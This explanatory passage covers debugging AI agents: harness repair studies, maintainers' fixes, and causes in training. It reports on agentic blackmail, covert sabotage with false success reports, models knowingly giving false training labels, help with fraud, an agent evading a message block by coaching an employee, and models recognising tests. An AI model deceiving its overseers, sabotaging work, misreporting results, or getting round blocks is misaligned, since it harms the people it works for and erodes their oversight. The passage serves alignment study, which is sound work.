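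The specification allowed changes to the agent's core code and to how the harness records the results of actions. It ruled out changes to the task data, test labels and the apps' public interfaces, because an automatic repair could otherwise pass by weakening its own tests. After the patch, the harness had to reveal errors from the apps and require evidence of an effect, such as a new payment request in the app's records, before it let the agent finish.

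A reminder in the prompt to include the email address would have fixed one field in one app. The harness repair reveals any request that fails silently while there is still time to correct it, although the model may still forget a field. But the repair could also cause a regression. Some tasks only ask for information and should change nothing, so the agent could never finish them if the check always required a change. Validation on other tasks can catch this mistake.

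Chen, Wang and colleagues tested HarnessFix on four benchmarks: AppWorld, GAIA (research questions), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks that an agent running GPT-5 mini completed, averaged over three runs.

| Version of the harness | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
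|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.3 | 45.3 | 36.7 | 17.6 |
| Complete HarnessFix | 61.7 | 57.3 | 43.0 | 26.5 |
| Repairs to prompts only | 50.6 | 48.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| Repairs without diagnosis from traces | 51.1 | 50.7 | 38.1 | 21.6 |
| Free edits instead of repair operators | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| Repairs accepted without validation | 55.6 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 24.5 |

Repairing only the prompts achieved about 40% of the full gain on GAIA, a quarter on SWE-bench Verified and a ninth on the other two benchmarks. Much of what was wrong with these harnesses was outside the prompts. For example, the GAIA harness couldn't open some document formats, which no instruction to the model could have fixed.

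Letting the repair agent make any code change, without the repair operators, worked little better than prompt repairs. The results were the same on three benchmarks and one percentage point better on SWE-bench Verified. The detailed trace also helped in choosing a repair. In 80 failed runs labelled by human annotators, the choice of repair operator matched theirs 82.5% of the time with the full trace representation, compared with 51.3% with the raw log.

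The Terminal-Bench test set has only 34 tasks, so the rise from 17.6% to 26.5% means about three more tasks solved. Meta-Harness, an earlier method that edits harness code by trial and error using scores and past runs, scored 2.6 to 5.0 percentage points lower than HarnessFix on the four benchmarks and used 64% to 101% more tokens.

A harness repair should also help other models if it corrects a fault any model would run into. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by running four other models in the GAIA harness they had repaired using GPT-5 mini's failures.

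| Model | Original harness | Harness repaired for GPT-5 mini | Harness repaired for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 63.3 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

In a transfer test that covered only GAIA, repairs based on GPT-5 mini's failures improved all four other models, but by only about a third to three fifths as much as when HarnessFix used those models' own failures. Part of the repair seems to have removed faults that the models shared. The rest may have suited GPT-5 mini's mistakes, or the other models may have needed repairs that its failures didn't reveal. A developer who changes models can therefore expect to keep some of the benefit of old repairs and to need new ones.

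### New abilities and new instructions

AutoSaddler, the automatic method by Park and colleagues, divides changes to a harness by how they act on the agent. A capability patch changes code, for instance by adding a tool, fixing a faulty one or altering the agent's loop. A steering patch changes only text that the model reads, such as a prompt rule, a tool description or a reminder that appears before a tool call. Park and colleagues compared the agent's results on the same batch of training tasks before and after each patch.

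| Kind of patch | Failed tasks that now pass | Passed tasks that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 55% | 8% |
| Steering | 58% | 17% |

Both kinds of patch corrected failures about equally often, but steering patches caused twice as many regressions. This difference disappeared when Park and colleagues grouped the patches by the part of the harness they changed. Patches to prompts, tools and control code corrected 57% to 59% of failures and broke 14% to 19% of the tasks that had passed. A tool description is part of the tool, but it works like a prompt because the model has to read it and decide when it applies. A developer who plans to "fix the tool" should therefore decide whether to change what the tool does or only what the model reads about it.

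The formula given earlier for the overall effect of a fix shows how much the regressions matter. If a share $w$ of tasks fails before the patch, a patch with fix rate $c$ and regression rate $r$ raises the overall success rate only when

$$w > \frac{r}{c + r}.$$

With the rates in the table, a capability patch does more good than harm once more than about 13% of tasks fail, and a steering patch once more than about 23% do. An agent that fails 15% of its tasks would, on average, improve with a capability patch and get worse with a steering patch.

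These thresholds are only rough, for three reasons. Even an unchanged agent passes some tasks it failed before and fails some it passed, so chance inflates all four rates. AutoSaddler tries capability patches before steering patches, so the steering patches started from a different harness and perhaps from harder failures. The rates also come from the training tasks that prompted the patches, so the fix rates are probably higher than they would be on new tasks.

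Park and colleagues also tested the repairing agent without the categories and the fixed order, so that it could choose any kind of change. In that test, 91.5% of its patches were steering patches, probably because text is the easiest thing to edit. The final harness solved 56.9% of the test tasks on GAIA2, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, compared with 62.0% for the full method and 53.0% for the original harness. Few of the patches added new tools, but those that did improved results on their training batch 83% of the time.

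Choosing which patches to keep mattered more than the kind of patch. When Park and colleagues removed both the step that tests patches on other tasks and the review of why each patch had worked or failed, the final harness solved only 50.6% of tasks, slightly below the original, though the difference is within the variation between runs. A code change can be too broad as easily as a rule can. For example, the redirected messaging tool mentioned earlier came from this version of the experiment.

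AutoSaddler also raised scores from 37.3% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 40.0% to 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In most of these experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 both ran the agent and wrote the patches. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran the agent in the improved GAIA2 harness, its score rose from 30.0% to 35.6%, a smaller gain than Opus 4.6 made. The repairs in HarnessFix also produced smaller gains when transferred.

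### What maintainers merge

Automatic repair methods are still experimental, and people make most repairs to widely used agents. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied 255 reports of bugs that arose when a harness mishandled a model's response, and recorded how the projects' developers dealt with each one. The developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed the fault to the model in 39. They discussed another 116 without settling where the fix belonged, and never responded to the remaining 38. The table shows the five kinds of model behaviour that are most informative about these decisions.

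| What the model did | Reports | Harness fix merged | Attributed to the model | Typical merged fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed an unexpected value to a tool | 62 | 22 | 5 | Check the value before running the tool |
| Replied in the wrong format | 49 | 18 | 5 | Accept more formats, or remind the model of the right one |
| Called a tool or argument that doesn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 | Check the name against the list of tools |
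| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 | Accept looser wording, strengthen the prompt or stop endless loops |
| Made a false claim about what it had seen or done | 20 | 1 | 5 | Too few to show a pattern |

Maintainers merged harness fixes most often when a program could recognise the fault from the model's output alone. Code can detect an undefined file path or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. But an agent that ignores an instruction or invents a result usually produces a fluent, well-formed reply, so the harness could only catch the fault by comparing the reply with the instruction or the record of tool calls.

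Some merged fixes changed what the harness accepted instead of what the model did. In one LangChain report, the model had to answer YES or NO but wrote "Not relevant (NO)", which the harness could not parse. The maintainers made the harness accept such answers. This fully fixed the problem because the reply contained the required answer and only the strict parsing had failed.

In other reports, users and developers disagreed about where to make the fix. One user complained that Codex had overwritten changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In another report, Codex said it was still working after its turn had ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stopped unexpectedly, but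 a developer answered that little besides training the model would help. Such a notice wouldn't stop the false claim, but it would be useful containment while the developers improved the model, because users would know that nothing was running.

Maintainers accepted the merged fixes, but Chen, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the failures came back, so a merged fix may not have worked. Users wrote harness changes for 114 of the reports, and the projects merged only 43 of those changes. Some of the others were closed after waiting for more information, so a rejected fix wasn't necessarily bad.

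### The right file and the wrong change

Finding the right component, or even the right file, may not be enough to repair a fault. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed the attempts of 19 coding agents at the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. All 19 agents failed to fix 55 of the bugs. Twelve of those looked easy, because the developers' fix changed at most ten lines in a single file and human annotators had judged that each would take less than an hour. The best agent found the file that the developers had changed in all twelve cases and edited it in ten, but it never fixed the bug.

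They attribute these failures to gaps in the agents' knowledge and in their understanding of how a program's parts depend on each other. One of the bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution internally and keeps the original value separately. Saved figures contained the doubled value, so each round of saving and loading doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' three-line fix resets the value when the figure is saved. Halving the resolution on loading would also stop the doubling, but it would give the wrong resolution to any figure saved on an ordinary screen, where the value was already right.

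The agents may not be to blame for all twelve failures, because a bug can also go unsolved when its tests check for something that isn't in the bug report. Compared with similarly small bugs that every agent fixed, the twelve had about twice as many failing tests that a fix had to make pass. But three of the twelve had only one such test, so the number of tests can't be the whole explanation.

A person or an LLM repairing a harness can make the same mistake. In the shop, someone could change the lookup tool's code to subtract a month from every shipping date before returning it. That change would be in the right file, and it would make the agent refuse the refund for the lamp. But the agent would also refuse nearly every valid refund, because the shipping date still isn't a reliable guide to when the customer bought the item.

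### Choosing between data, tool, prompt, code, permission and model

The reruns that identify a cause usually also narrow down where to make the fix. The table lists six findings, where to make the fix for each, and an example of each from the shop.

| What the developer finds | Where to make the fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stored information is wrong | Data | The database has the wrong purchase date for an order |
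| The stored information is right, but the agent receives it incomplete or mislabelled | Tool | The lookup tool leaves out the purchase date |
| The agent has the facts and acts correctly once somebody states the rule | Prompt | Nobody told the agent about the 30-day limit |
| The agent has the facts and the rule but still breaks it in some runs, and a program can detect this | Control code | The agent sometimes miscounts the days |
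| The agent can do something that none of its tasks require | Permission | The agent can delete customer accounts |
| The agent has the facts and the rule but still fails in different harnesses, and no program can detect the error | Model | The agent misjudges what a confused customer is asking for |

It makes sense to check first whether the agent has the information it needs, because neither a better prompt nor a stronger model can make up for missing information. If a stored record is wrong, it is better to correct the record than to have the tool adjust it, because other tools and the shop's staff may read the same record.

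A prompt rule can supply a missing instruction. It is also often the only practical fix when the right action depends on a judgement that can't be written as code, such as when to pass an upset customer to a member of staff. The regression rates in AutoSaddler suggest that developers should test a new rule above all on requests it isn't supposed to affect.

Control code suits a rule that a program can check exactly, such as the 30-day limit, which depends on two dates and a number. The check should sit at a point that every payment passes through. Code is a poor choice when the rule has exceptions that depend on the conversation. If the shop's staff sometimes grant late refunds out of goodwill, a strict check will block those too unless staff have a way to approve exceptions.

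If some tasks need a risky action, the developer has to keep the permission but can put a condition inside the tool or require a person's approval. Approval takes time on every request, so it makes most sense for actions that are rare, seriously harmful if done wrongly, and hard to reverse.

Sometimes a fix seems likely to work equally well in either of two places. The developer can then build both and compare them on cases that neither was based on, including cases the agent already handled correctly. Yoon and Kim's router shows why this comparison is worthwhile even when the cause is certain. If the results are close, the lower regression rate of capability patches is a modest reason to prefer the change in code.

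Changing the model makes sense when the agent still fails with the right information, a clear rule and a different harness. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents that shared a model succeeded and failed on the same tasks far more often than agents that shared a framework (the harness around the model). The differences between frameworks also shrank as models improved, and the prompts built into them had less influence on stronger models. A better model may therefore fix reasoning failures that a developer has tried to correct with instructions. This isn't certain, since a stronger model in Yoon and Kim's router changed almost nothing. The developer can check with little effort by running the failed cases on the new model before switching.

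## What if the cause lies in the model's training?

If an agent still fails even when it has the right information, a clear rule and a different harness, the cause is probably in its model's training. Companies usually train a model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

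A cause in training is harder to find than one in a harness. No single parameter corresponds to a behaviour, and changing a suspected cause to see whether the behaviour changes can mean training the model again. Usually only the company that made the model can do that, so the most detailed accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, each writing about its own models. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts.

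### The goblins in OpenAI's models

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming at first. When mentions of the creatures became still more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked for the cause.

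The mentions turned out to be concentrated in one optional setting, the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. This setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78.$$

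This made it less likely that the model had picked up a trend from the internet, since a trend should have appeared more evenly. The remaining explanations were that the Nerdy prompt itself might cause the odd metaphors, or that the training for that personality might have encouraged them. OpenAI suspected the training because the habit had grown from one model to the next.

To test this, the company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses to the same tasks that the model had generated during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher. If the words had made no difference to the score, the figure should have been around half.

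The comparison held the task constant, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. The words themselves may not have caused the higher scores, though, because responses that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. In either case, training made responses with creature words more likely.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model learned a general habit of mentioning goblins, even without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If mentions tripled with the prompt, for example, they also roughly tripled without it, though from a much lower level.

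OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers often reuse a model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the model can learn to imitate phrases that were rewarded earlier. The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also contained raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

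This is an unusually complete analysis of a cause in training. OpenAI found where the behaviour was concentrated, compared responses to the same task, and explained the cases that the first finding didn't cover. It did not report the most direct test, which would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. The evidence for the cause is therefore strong but mostly observational.

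### Why retiring the personality wasn't enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. Most of that drop required no change to the model, because removing a setting that accounts for two thirds of the mentions removes most of them, even if the model uses the words just as often everywhere else.

Retiring the Nerdy personality was only a symptom fix for the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI never offered the personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so its training still included material that encouraged the habit.

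For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. These changes act on the cause, but the April account doesn't show how well they worked because it gives no figures for a model trained after them.

OpenAI needed a quicker remedy for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to the prompt in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mention of six named creatures and all others "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The rule is broad enough to stop the model from switching to another animal, but its exception still lets a programmer get help with a game about goblins.

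The instruction works only in the harness that contains it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* reports that people who ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate harness for personal agents, noticed the agent calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Developers of other harnesses would have to add a similar rule themselves. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the creature references. The instruction was containment, in the terms used earlier, and it was a reasonable choice because the habit did little harm and the company was already changing the training for later models.

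### Three explanations for blackmail

Anthropic used similar methods on a more serious problem. Its Claude models were among those that resorted to blackmail in the 2025 experiment described earlier, where prohibitions in the prompt didn't fully stop the behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes in the training of the Claude 4 models:

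1. The training meant to make the model behave well had accidentally rewarded this kind of conduct.
2. Training for other purposes, such as general ability, had produced it as a side effect.
3. The safety training had left a gap, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. An agent that reads a company's email and sends messages on its own is in a very different position. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the test's prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might.

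In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This would be expected if safety training shaped a character named Claude more than it shaped the model's general idea of how AIs behave. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

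The researchers then tried to change that general idea. They trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it generic chat training. None of the stories were written with blackmail or the other test scenarios in mind. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories.

They also tested whether the lack of agent-like training mattered. They took existing safety tasks from reinforcement learning, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the tasks. The model improved on the misbehaviour tests somewhat faster than with the plain chats, which suggests that this lack had mattered. Some of the extra improvement may have come from the new system prompts, since they were added along with the tools.

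Lastly, the researchers continued reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model, and behaviour improved, even in the version without any of the new safety data. If the rewards had taught the model to misbehave, more training should have made its behaviour worse, so this is good evidence against the first explanation. It is weaker evidence against the second because these runs used only tasks about avoiding harm, so a side effect of training the model to write code, for example, would not have shown up.

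A successful remedy also doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. Good stories and better examples might reduce blackmail wherever the tendency came from, just as several different corrections can fix the same failed run. The third explanation fits all the results better than the others, but another part of training may still have contributed.

### Training on the test and training on advice

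Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on scenarios like the ones it had failed. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a rival system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI refrained, and tested how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime.

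| Added training data | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

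The first attempt helped surprisingly little, although every example showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very similar to the tests. To get better examples, the researchers temporarily added an instruction to the prompt while generating the responses. One version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to be open about its uncertainty and to work within established rules. They deleted the instruction before training. The new responses contained the same right action but also explained why it was right, and the rate fell to about 3%. (The model gave these explanations in its visible response, since the researchers had switched off its separate reasoning.)

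The data for the last row of the table was very different. In it, a person asks for advice about a situation in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The model declines to pick a threshold by itself, suggests ways to speed up approval, and recommends that the people responsible for operations take part in the decision. The user faces the dilemma, and the model uses no tools and takes no action. Yet this data had about the same effect on test results as 28 times as much data from scenarios that resembled the tests.

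The advice format alone doesn't explain this. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. Removing the step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The quality of the responses therefore mattered far more than the quality of the questions.

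The biggest difference appeared outside the three tests, in Anthropic's automated assessment, which puts models in a wider range of simulated situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result of those compared. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training. Those two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

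Anthropic combined the advice with another method, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. This experiment used a different starting point and test, so its results can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

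Kutasov and colleagues expect these methods to do little against a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour, because the model would still learn to earn that reward. OpenAI's goblins came from such a reward, and the remedy was to remove it. Claude's blackmail probably came from a gap in training, in which case the remedy was to add what was missing. A developer who knows only that training caused a behaviour can't tell which remedy to use.

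### How narrow training can make a test uninformative

A test shows how a model will behave elsewhere only if the same tendency causes failures both in the test and outside it. Training on scenarios like the test can make its results misleading by lowering the failure rate in the test while leaving the tendency in place elsewhere.

Suppose a model has the broad tendency and misbehaves in 22% of test runs, as Claude Sonnet 4 did on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row is

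$$0.78^{20} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Twenty clean runs would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed. Now suppose the developer trains the model on similar scenarios until it misbehaves in only 1% of test runs, but its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The chance of 20 clean runs becomes

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%.$$

A model that had lost the tendency would also pass almost every time, so the developer can no longer tell from the result whether the tendency is gone. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general. They still think it sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific trick for getting a model to break its rules. In that case, the training data covers nearly all the situations where the problem occurs.

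A test can also lose its value if the model recognises it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being evaluated. The model's blackmail rate on the original test rose from 0% to about 7%. Interfering with a model's internal workings can have other effects, but the result suggests that the 0% rate depended partly on the model recognising the test.

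### Training against several tests at once

If narrow training is the problem, one answer is to generate variants of the failure before training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that starts from a single example of unwanted behaviour. The system identifies possible triggers, generates related categories of requests, and keeps some of the most different categories out of training. For each category, it also generates harmless requests that look similar, to test whether the model becomes too cautious.

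A3 was tested on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. After training, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, failed in 5.3% of cases in the categories that A3 had set aside. On a sycophancy benchmark made by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. That is a real improvement but much less impressive than the first result, possibly because A3's own variants still resembled its training data. On Llama 3.1, another small model, the improvement was only a little over two percentage points. That model easily lost other abilities during training, so A3 had used 85% of its training budget to preserve them.

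In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further and let agents invent the training methods (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each of ten kinds of failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, and used the score to plan the next attempt. The agents could not copy responses from a stronger model or use test questions as training data, and a separate monitor checked their code.

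The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ values and takes the $n$th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by improving only on the easiest benchmark.

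| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed on target benchmarks | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% | 2 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
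| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group | 60% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool results | 79% | 2 times |
| Deception | States something it has reason to think is false | 82% | 4.5 times |
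| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |

Each failure also had a withheld benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the method that did best on the target benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld one. Some withheld benchmarks differed more from the training than others. In the one for prompt injection, the model had to use tools, as an agent does. The one for power seeking consisted of other games from the same collection, so success there is weaker evidence of a general fix.

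The researchers then applied a method for each failure to a larger model, and the gains on the withheld benchmark remained. Anthropic's summary describes these models as up to 4.7 times larger. The full paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives that figure for power seeking, the largest of the ten ratios. The study also gives a figure of 4.5, but only for deception, where the method moved from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to one with 9 billion.

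The final check was an audit with Petri, a tool that uses one language model to invent scenarios and talk to the model being tested for several turns. It is the most independent of the tests, because the researchers had used the withheld benchmarks to choose among the leading methods but had not used the audit to choose anything. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

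The size of the improvement depended on the failure. The audit scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which matches the large gain on the benchmarks. The score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, just over a quarter of the way to the best possible score, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on its target benchmarks. For deception, an average method did about as well in the audit as the winning one. The later attempts may have improved the benchmark scores more than the behaviour, but the researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they do not draw a conclusion.

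In a further experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had similar results, with almost no average gain on the tests they hadn't seen. Some of their rejected methods scored very well by making the model refuse harmless requests too, much as hiding the refund tool stops valid refunds as well as wrongful ones.

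The accepted methods may also have caused regressions. A method failed the ability check only if a drop was too large to be chance, which with such small samples meant roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following precise instructions dropped in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be chance. The claim that the methods preserved general ability is therefore too strong for instruction-following, which matters a great deal for agents.

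Most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. To test the approach on a much stronger one, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from Petri audits, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve that same score, so it isn't independent evidence that the fix generalised.

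Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge other limits. Their method works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure, and it is better suited to fixing known failures than to finding new ones. Benchmarks and audits only approximate real use, and they didn't check whether the gains persist after extensive further training.

### New failures in the summer of 2026

Lynch and colleagues went looking for new ones. They wrote simulated workplaces in which an agent might do harm, ran current models in them, and kept adjusting the scenarios until something interesting happened. They describe four kinds of misconduct:

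- **Covert sabotage:** Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory. It secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted this only when a colleague asked direct questions.
- **Help with fraud:** GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who had paid himself $35,000. It sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a company record at his request.
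- **False labels:** Several Claude models had to judge whether another model had followed instructions. They knowingly gave the wrong answer when the right one would have helped train future models not to refuse on moral grounds.
- **Coaching a whistleblower:** Claude Opus 4.5 believed that a company was misreporting a safety result. After the harness blocked its own messages to outsiders, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a post in a chat channel shared with researchers at other laboratories.

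The table shows how often some of the models did three of these things. The first three columns of figures count runs out of 20, and the last gives the share of 90 judgements.

| Model | Sabotaged in secret | Interfered openly | Tampered with records | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 83.3% |
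| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 14.4% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models or predict how often such behaviour occurs in real use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and developed each scenario mainly against a few models. The transcripts for the labelling test also came from a Claude model's refusals, on subjects that Claude models seem to treat as important.

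The labelling experiment gives the clearest evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed one sentence and kept everything else the same. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a false label in 74.4% of cases when told that a truthful label would discourage refusals in future models, but in only 3.3% when told that the false label would discourage them. Better prompts greatly reduced false labelling but did not eliminate it. A stricter definition of the labels lowered the rate for all the Claude models, to between 6.7% and 23.3%. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, they gave false labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

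Only the results for the Claude models can be evidence that Anthropic's fix failed, since the other companies' models never received its training. Anthropic has used the newer methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and Lynch and colleagues confirm that it has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test. The fix has therefore not failed in the simplest sense, which would be the old behaviour coming back.

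Helping with fraud looks like a different fault from blackmail. In the blackmail test, the model acted against the people it worked for, whereas when it helped with fraud, it did what its user asked and generally failed to recognise the harm. A change that makes an agent less willing to defy people wouldn't necessarily make it better at noticing a crime.

The false labels are closer to the original problem. The models were mostly defending a moral principle and not their own survival, but they still deceived the people they worked for to get a result they preferred, when they could have objected openly. The advice data specifically covered cases where someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The false labels seem better understood as a variant of the original fault that the training didn't fully reach, because the training was supposed to teach the general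 principle. This reading defines the fault as acting against the people the model works for instead of openly declining, which is closer to how Kutasov and colleagues understood the blackmail. The false labels would be a new fault only if the original were defined more narrowly, as blackmailing people when threatened with replacement.

A third possibility is that the training made this problem worse. A model that has learned to reason carefully about right and wrong might also become more likely to act on its own conclusions. The case studies don't show that this happened, but they can't rule it out, because they don't compare models with and without the new training. Anthropic could find out by running the labelling test on two copies of one model that differ only in whether they were trained on the ethical advice. A lower rate of false labels in the trained copy would mean that the training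 had reduced the problem, an equal rate that it had no effect, and a higher rate that it had made the problem worse.

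## Which test cases show that a fix reached the cause?

Wherever a developer makes a fix, its tests must give different results depending on whether the cause is still there. A developer who knows the cause can turn the original incident into a set of test cases, because they can tell which details matter and which could have been different.

As shown earlier, the refund agent goes wrong exactly when $s \le 30 < b$, where $b$ is the number of days since the purchase and $s$ the number since the latest shipment. A variant keeps that condition true and changes something else, such as the customer's wording or which tools are working that day. A preservation case makes the condition false by changing as little as possible. The agent already handles this case correctly and must still do so after the fix.

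### Nine cases from one refund

The table adds more cases to the four used earlier to compare fixes. Before each run, the harness restores the same copy of the shop's database and sets the date. After the run, a program reads the order's refund and store credit records and compares them with the table's last column.

| Kind of case | Situation | $b$ | $s$ | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
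| Reproduction | The original customer asks for a refund on the lamp | 45 | 10 | No refund, no credit |
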